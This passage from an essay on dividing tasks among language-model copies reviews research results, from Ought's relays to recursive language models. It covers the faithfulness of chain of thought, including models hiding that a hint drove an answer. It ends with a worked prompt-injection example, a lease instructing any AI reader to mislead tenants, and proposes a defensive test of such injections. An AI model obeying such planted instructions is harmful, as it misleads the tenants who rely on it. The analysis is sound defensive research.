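Shah had expected the relay to go badly. Before anyone played, he predicted that a puzzle one person might solve in five hours would take a relay more than 50 times as long. That would be over 250 hours of work, or more than 1,500 players with ten minutes each. He was more hopeful about a 45-minute puzzle, but thought the fifth player might ignore the others' work and solve it alone, much as Wentworth's informant later described. Shah therefore saw no reason to change his mind when most of the relays failed.

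Another defender said nobody had expected a small group to solve hard textbook exercises without extra help. Ought had talked from early on about larger trees in which software would reuse people's decisions. On this account, Ought chose tests that would support a case for safety if they succeeded but would not show the idea was unworkable if they failed. This is a sensible way to look for a promising method, but it makes the idea hard to refute, because a supporter can always ask for a larger tree.

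Failure would have been harder to explain away if practised judges had done no better with five levels of argument than with one, since Ought expected accuracy to improve with depth. A stricter test would give workers an oracle, someone who has read everything and answers any short subquestion honestly and correctly. If skilled workers still often got the main question wrong, the fault would have to lie in the questions they asked or in how they combined the answers, because the size of the tree and mistakes further down could not be to blame.

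## What happens when language models do the small parts?

Language models fit the role of a member better than Ought's volunteers did, because an operator can run thousands of fresh copies cheaply. Researchers have mostly used them to test whether a model can finish longer tasks when the work is divided. A few have also tested faithfulness, meaning whether a model's written reasoning is what produced its answer. Researchers have paid the least attention to misleading input, although Christiano wanted messages kept small to protect members from it.

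### Early trials

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, trained models on five algorithmic problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network. A hand-written program stood in for the human and split each question into parts. Copies of the model answered the parts, and the model learned from the combined answers. It did nearly as well as a model trained directly on the correct answers. The experiment tested only the training loop, because the program already contained a good way to divide each question.

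In *Recursively summarizing books with human feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI had a version of GPT-3 summarise short passages of a book, then summarise the summaries, until one summary covered the whole book. People could rate each step without reading the book. The final summaries matched the quality of human-written ones for about 5% of books.

EleutherAI, a research group, gave GPT-3 arithmetic that it could rarely do in one go. With nested expressions such as (9 + (1 − 3) × 7) × 6, writing out every step raised accuracy from 15% to 66% at the shallowest level of nesting, and from 1.6% to 17% at the deepest. But all the steps were in one context, so no copy worked in isolation. Another test used separate calls for a problem that defined a function h in terms of g, and g in terms of f. One call listed the values it needed, other calls worked them out, and a further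 call combined them. Accuracy was 22% at the first level, compared with 2.8% for direct answers, but fell to 5.7% at the second and 0.9% at the third.

Errors in the instructions may have caused some of the failures. One published sample prompt defines g(x) as 2f(x + 1) + 5f(x − 3), so g(5) requires f(6) and f(2), but the subquestions in its worked example are for f(3) and f(7). Another gives 4 × 8 + 4 × 11 as 35 + 38. If GPT-3 was given these examples, it was learning to divide questions wrongly, and the trial understates what it could do.

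EleutherAI also tested GPT-3 on word problems, which require working out which calculation to do. It scored between 20.8% and 22.5%, about the same as the 20% expected from guessing among five choices, and sample solutions didn't help.

### Each subquestion in a fresh context

Models often answer better when they write out their reasoning first, a technique called chain of thought. But the written reasoning can be misleading. For example, a model may pick an answer because the user hinted at it, then write an argument that never mentions the hint.

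Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) at Anthropic tested a remedy in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*. Under *factored decomposition*, the model splits a question into subquestions, fresh copies answer them separately, and the model uses their replies to answer the original question. Suppose someone asks whether a beagle may live in a flat where dogs must weigh under ten kilograms. A copy that receives only "How much does an adult beagle weigh?" can't adjust the weight to suit a conclusion, because nothing in its prompt indicates which conclusion the person wants.

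To measure faithfulness, the researchers cut the written reasoning short or put a mistake in it, then checked whether the final answer changed. If the answer stayed the same, the model probably wasn't relying on what it wrote. They also added misleading hints, such as a user's suggestion of a wrong answer or sample questions whose correct answer was always A. Factored decomposition was more faithful than both chain of thought and writing out subquestions and answers in a single context. It kept only some of the accuracy that chain of thought adds.

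The loss may be worth accepting for a judge, since she can check stated reasoning only if it is the real reasoning. But if corrupting any step changes the answer, one bad member can spoil it. The sensitivity that counts as faithfulness in this test would therefore be a weakness in a group whose members sometimes fail.

The model at the top also read the whole question when it wrote the subquestions and when it combined the replies. In meta-execution, Ruth could give Sam a pointer to the lease without reading the lease herself.

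### Recursive language models

*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a similar system, which stores the user's whole prompt as a variable in a programming environment. The main copy of the model, called the root, at first sees only instructions for using the environment and a description of the variable, such as its length and opening characters.

Suppose a tenants' association uploads 5,000 leases, 40 million characters in all, and asks how many of them forbid dogs. The root might read the first few hundred characters and find that each lease begins with the same heading. It could then write a short program to split the text at those headings, send each lease to a fresh copy with the question "Does this lease forbid dogs?", and store the replies in a list. Another line of code counts the "yes" replies. If the root prints something, the system shows only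 a short part, so a long reply can't fill the root's context. The run ends when the root puts an answer in a variable reserved for it.

A variable name works like a pointer. The root can pass on characters 10,000 to 20,000 without reading them, and it can store a copy's reply in another variable unread. The root also starts with a nearly generic message and has to decide how to examine the request behind it, which resembles the level of indirection in meta-execution.

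Recursive language models and meta-execution differ most in how much each copy reads. The instructions for GPT-5 say that a copy can handle about 500,000 characters, and add "don't be afraid to put a lot of context into them". Christiano's safest set of inputs probably allows two to six words. A recursive language model can also decide once to write a loop that sends out thousands of questions, while a meta-execution group would have to choose each step or reuse a saved one.

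Zhang and colleagues tested the system with GPT-5 as the root and the smaller GPT-5-mini for the copies. One task had questions about large collections of code, and another had research questions whose answers were scattered among 1,000 documents. The OOLONG task requires a model to classify nearly every entry in a long list and then count or compare the results. OOLONG-Pairs uses questions about pairs of entries, so the work grows with the square of the list's length. The scores are out of 100.

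| System | Code | Research | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 reading the prompt directly | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Prompt in a variable, no copies | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| One level of copies | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Three levels of copies | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

GPT-5 scored zero on the research questions because the documents were 6 to 11 million tokens (short pieces of text) long, and its limit was 272,000. Most of the improvement on the first two tasks came from putting the prompt in a variable, before any copies were used. OpenCode, an ordinary coding assistant, scored 64.0 and 94.0 on those two tasks when its input was in a file. The copies helped mainly on the other two tasks, where searching for keywords can't replace reading every entry.

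The system with one level of copies cost $0.99 per question on average, less than the $1.50 to $2.75 it would cost to have GPT-5-mini read all the research documents. But a few runs went on much longer than the rest. Without a meta-execution budget to stop it, another model, Qwen3-Coder, made thousands of calls for simple tasks until the researchers added a warning.

More levels didn't help every model. On OOLONG, Qwen3-Coder's score fell from 48.0 with one level to 32.0 with three. It often wrote faulty code, and each copy that could write its own programs could introduce more faults.

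These tests measure ability on long inputs. Zhang and colleagues also tried shorter problems that require long reasoning, where the main difficulty was finding a good way to divide the problem. GPT-5.2 solved 38.7% of them alone and 50.6% as a recursive language model. But the recursive version did worse on maths, scoring 5.6% compared with 26.0% alone, and on computer science, scoring 11.0% compared with 40.4%. When the researchers added hints about how to divide the problems, it scored 32.0% on maths, 46.0% on computer science and 65.6% overall. Ought's participants also had trouble finding good divisions, and a model that runs thousands of copies can waste far more work on a bad one.

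A model can learn some of this skill. The researchers trained the much smaller Qwen3-8B as a root on 1,000 runs collected from Qwen3-Coder. Its scores on the four main tasks rose by a median of 28.3%, although the training runs came from other tasks. Unlike a model trained by distillation, Qwen3-8B still needed the copies, because it had learned to direct them rather than replace them.

A small independent trial also found an improvement. *Recursive Language Models reduce context rot and 2.5× accuracy on BrowseComp‑Plus*, a blog post from November 2025, describes a simpler design in which a second model read the search results and sent the main model a summary of about 500 tokens. The main model answered five of 20 research questions correctly with this design, compared with two when it read the results itself, but took 2.6 times as long. The trial is only weak support for the original results,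 because a difference of three questions could easily be luck and this design had no program that could call copies of the model in a loop.

### A million moves without a mistake

Long tasks are hard partly because even a small chance of error at each step adds up. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tackled this using the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks, the shortest solution takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves. In 2025 the best models working alone could reliably solve it with five or six disks, or up to 63 moves. Meyerson and colleagues used 20 disks, which require 1,048,575 moves.

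The MAKER system gives every move to new copies of GPT-4.1-mini, a small and cheap model. Each copy receives the rules, a strategy for solving the puzzle, the current position and the previous move. It returns the next move and the resulting position. The program discards any reply that is longer than 750 tokens or badly formatted, and keeps querying new copies until one answer leads every other by k votes.

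If each copy is right with probability p, and all the wrong votes go to the same alternative, the vote picks the right move with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

Suppose p is 99.9%. A single copy per move would make about 1,049 wrong moves on average over the whole puzzle. If the winning answer needs a lead of two votes, the average falls to about one wrong move, and the chance of a perfect run is 35%. With a lead of three, that chance rises to 99.9%. MAKER used a lead of three and completed every move correctly. According to the formula, even copies that are wrong one time in ten would probably succeed with a lead of eight.

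Small steps are essential to this result. When copies vote on a series of moves, two copies agree only if every move matches, and long series rarely match. If p is 99.9%, having each copy produce 10,000 moves instead of one would make the whole puzzle more than 10,000 times as expensive to solve with the same reliability.

The formula also assumes that no move is much harder than the others. When the researchers ran GPT-4.1-mini twice on 10,000 randomly chosen moves, it never got the same move wrong twice. But one move in the full puzzle needed 18 rounds of voting, for no obvious reason. Discarding strange replies helped with such cases. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time. Removing them, along with badly formatted replies, reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

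MAKER shows that many small, unreliable steps can produce a reliable result. It tests how well models carry out a plan, because the prompt contained the strategy and the models didn't have to decide how to divide the puzzle. A short computer program could also solve it, as the researchers acknowledge. Each copy of the model also read the complete position of the puzzle, which is easy with 20 disks, but no copy could read all of a thousand-page safety case.

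Meyerson and colleagues suggest that this kind of division could also make AI safer, since a copy with a narrow job is easier to audit and has fewer chances to conspire with others. The puzzle can't test that claim, because no copy had anything to gain by cheating. They also report promising early results from a version in which copies propose ways to divide a multiplication problem and vote on them, which is closer to what a meta-execution group has to do.

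### When every copy makes the same mistake

The same approach failed on a much shorter puzzle. In Checkers Jumping, two blocks of n coloured pieces each swap places along a line by sliding and jumping, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) asked fresh copies of a model for each move, with the strategy in the prompt, and had the copies vote until one answer was three votes ahead. OpenAI's o4-mini could not get beyond n = 11, which takes 143 moves.

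o4-mini got most moves right almost every time, but from n = 12 onwards it got a few wrong more than half the time. Requiring more votes on such a move makes the right answer less likely to win. If each copy is right 40% of the time, requiring a lead of three votes gives the right answer only 23% of the time, and requiring a lead of ten gives it less than 2% of the time. One such move is enough to ruin the whole solution, because the next copy accepts the position it receives and cannot detect an earlier mistake.

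Pushkin and Abbé improved the results by giving copies a slightly wider view. If the first copies to examine a move disagree, new ones write out the next eight moves, some starting from the current position and others from the one before. Writing further ahead sometimes exposes a mistake, because a bad move leads to a position that doesn't fit the strategy. The system then settles the disputed move by a vote among these longer attempts. With this change, o4-mini solved puzzles up to n = 13, or 195 moves.

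Unlike MAKER, the voting version did not discard suspicious replies, so it wasn't an exact repeat. Pushkin and Abbé doubt that discarding them would help much when a model is confidently wrong, but they didn't test it. They also found that different models struggled with different moves, so a mixed group might outvote mistakes that copies of one model all share.

The result is evidence against making pieces as small as possible, but weaker evidence against meta-execution. In this puzzle each copy had one chance to reply and could not consult anyone, whereas a meta-execution member who was unsure about a move could ask a colleague where it would lead. She would have to notice that she was unsure, though, and copies of o4-mini could give the same wrong move without any sign of doubt.

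### Why a narrow view can help

Dividing a task saves space, because no copy has to keep all the earlier work in view. In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) calculate how much space this can save. In their design, a model may pause, call a fresh copy of itself on a subquestion, and continue when the answer comes back. The copy can call further copies, and its working disappears once it has answered.

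They prove that if S is at least the length of the input and each context can hold a number of tokens proportional to S, this design can solve any problem that takes up to 2^(cS) steps, where c is a constant. A single chain that keeps everything would need a context that grows with the number of steps. Their proof essentially carries the result about weak HCH and EXP over to a simplified language model.

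Saving space this way may take a great deal of extra time, because the basic design doesn't store answers for reuse. It also has no pointers, so a copy that needs to examine a long document must have room for it.

Yang and colleagues trained small models to decide who can win a game of Go on a 4 × 4 board. All the models learned from the same searches through possible moves. Some worked in a single chain, while the recursive ones gave each position to a new copy of the model. On positions like those in training, the single-chain model reproduced the whole search correctly 73.4% of the time and the recursive model 91.8%. On positions that required longer searches, the single-chain model did so 1.0% of the time and the recursive model 38.5%.

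The same experiment provides some evidence about faithfulness. On the familiar positions, the single-chain model named the right winner 96.9% of the time, but only 81.6% of its attempts combined the right winner with a valid search. For the recursive model, the figures were 99.2% and 96.9%. The two models were almost equally good at naming the winner, but the single-chain model was much more likely to reach the right answer through a search that didn't support it.

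The recursive model's advantage on longer searches may not come only from saving space. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* that hiding irrelevant text also changes what a model learns. They trained pairs of identical small models to evaluate expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1), where only the last digit of each result counts. One model in each pair read everything written so far, while the other read only the subproblem it was solving. Both learned from the same worked solutions.

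| Length of the solution, compared with the longest in training | Reads only the subproblem | Reads everything |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 times | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1 to 1.25 times | 99.3% | 79.0% |
| 1.5 to 2 times | 99.6% | 14.2% |
| 3 to 5 times | 92.4% | 10.1% |
| More than 5 times | 76.4% | 9.7% |

On the longest problems, the model that read everything did no better than guessing, which is right about 10% of the time with ten possible digits. The other model got worse only when some of the subproblems were longer than any it had trained on.

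Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to shortcuts. Suppose the result of an inner step often happens to equal the final answer in the training examples. A model that can see the inner result may learn to copy it, because copying is simpler than calculating, while a model that sees only its own subproblem has nothing to copy. The model that copies will do well on any test that resembles the training examples, but fail when the inner result and the final answer differ.

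Their proof assumes that training finds the shortest rule that fits the examples. Let R be the rule learned by a model that reads everything, and let V be the shortest rule that fits the examples using the subproblem alone. If R is shorter than V, then R must give a wrong answer to at least one training subproblem when the surrounding text is removed. Otherwise R would fit every example using the subproblem alone, and V would not be the shortest rule that does so.

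Hiding the surrounding text provably brings little benefit on problems like those in training, because a model that sees everything can learn to ignore what it doesn't need with only modestly more examples. In the experiment, that model needed more examples at first, then caught up.

Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, looked for the same effect in a larger model and more varied tasks. They trained Qwen3-30B, an open model, on short versions of six long-input tasks, both reading the text directly and as a recursive language model, then tested it on versions between two and 64 times as long. The direct version often scored higher in training, but much of its improvement disappeared on longer inputs. The recursive version improved more slowly, but its scores on the long versions closely followed its training scores. It could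 handle a longer input by sending out more pieces of the same size.

Isolation was not enough by itself. Another system could also call copies, but on short inputs it learned habits that stopped working when the input grew, such as reading a fixed portion of the data or writing out long lists by hand. A model that wrote code without calling copies also did well when a short program could solve the whole task. The copies were most useful when the pieces needed judgement, as in classifying thousands of entries by meaning.

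Training also carried over between subjects. A root trained to rank documents by writing style got better at ranking maths problems by how similar they were to one another, because the copies handled the content and the root only had to organise the work. Two of the three researchers had created recursive language models, so an independent replication would be valuable.

### Misleading input

Shortcuts mislead a model by accident, but experiments with them show that hiding text can protect it. Yang, Li and colleagues report in their summary, *How Recursive Language Models Generalize*, that models that read everything often followed clues that had been reliable only in training, while isolated copies couldn't see them. Anthropic's misleading hints come closer to an attack, because someone chose them to push the model towards a wrong answer. Both experiments test resistance to misleading text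 outside the subquestion, where isolation can remove it.

Christiano was worried about text that a member has to read to do her job. For example, a landlord could add a sentence to a lease telling any AI that reads it to report that the tenant has no right to complain. However the system divides the lease, some copy will receive that sentence. These experiments leave the main security claim for meta-execution untested, because none of them planted hostile instructions in the material and measured whether smaller pieces made those instructions less effective.

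The current design of recursive language models gives an attacker many opportunities, although they would be a natural place to try this. A copy may read half a million characters of hostile text, and its replies aren't limited to a fixed set of safe messages. If the root prints part of a reply, it reads words the attacker may have influenced. The root also writes programs that the system runs, so an attack that reached it could do more than produce a wrong answer. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab themselves describe guardrails for these systems as highly underexplored.

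A direct test could use a few hundred leases, half of them with a planted instruction. One system would read each lease whole, a second would divide it into pages, and a third would divide it into pieces of about six words. Comparing errors on the clean and altered leases would distinguish those caused by the attack from those caused by dividing the text. The attackers should know how each system divides the text and have time to adapt, since an instruction that fails in one piece might succeed when spread over several.
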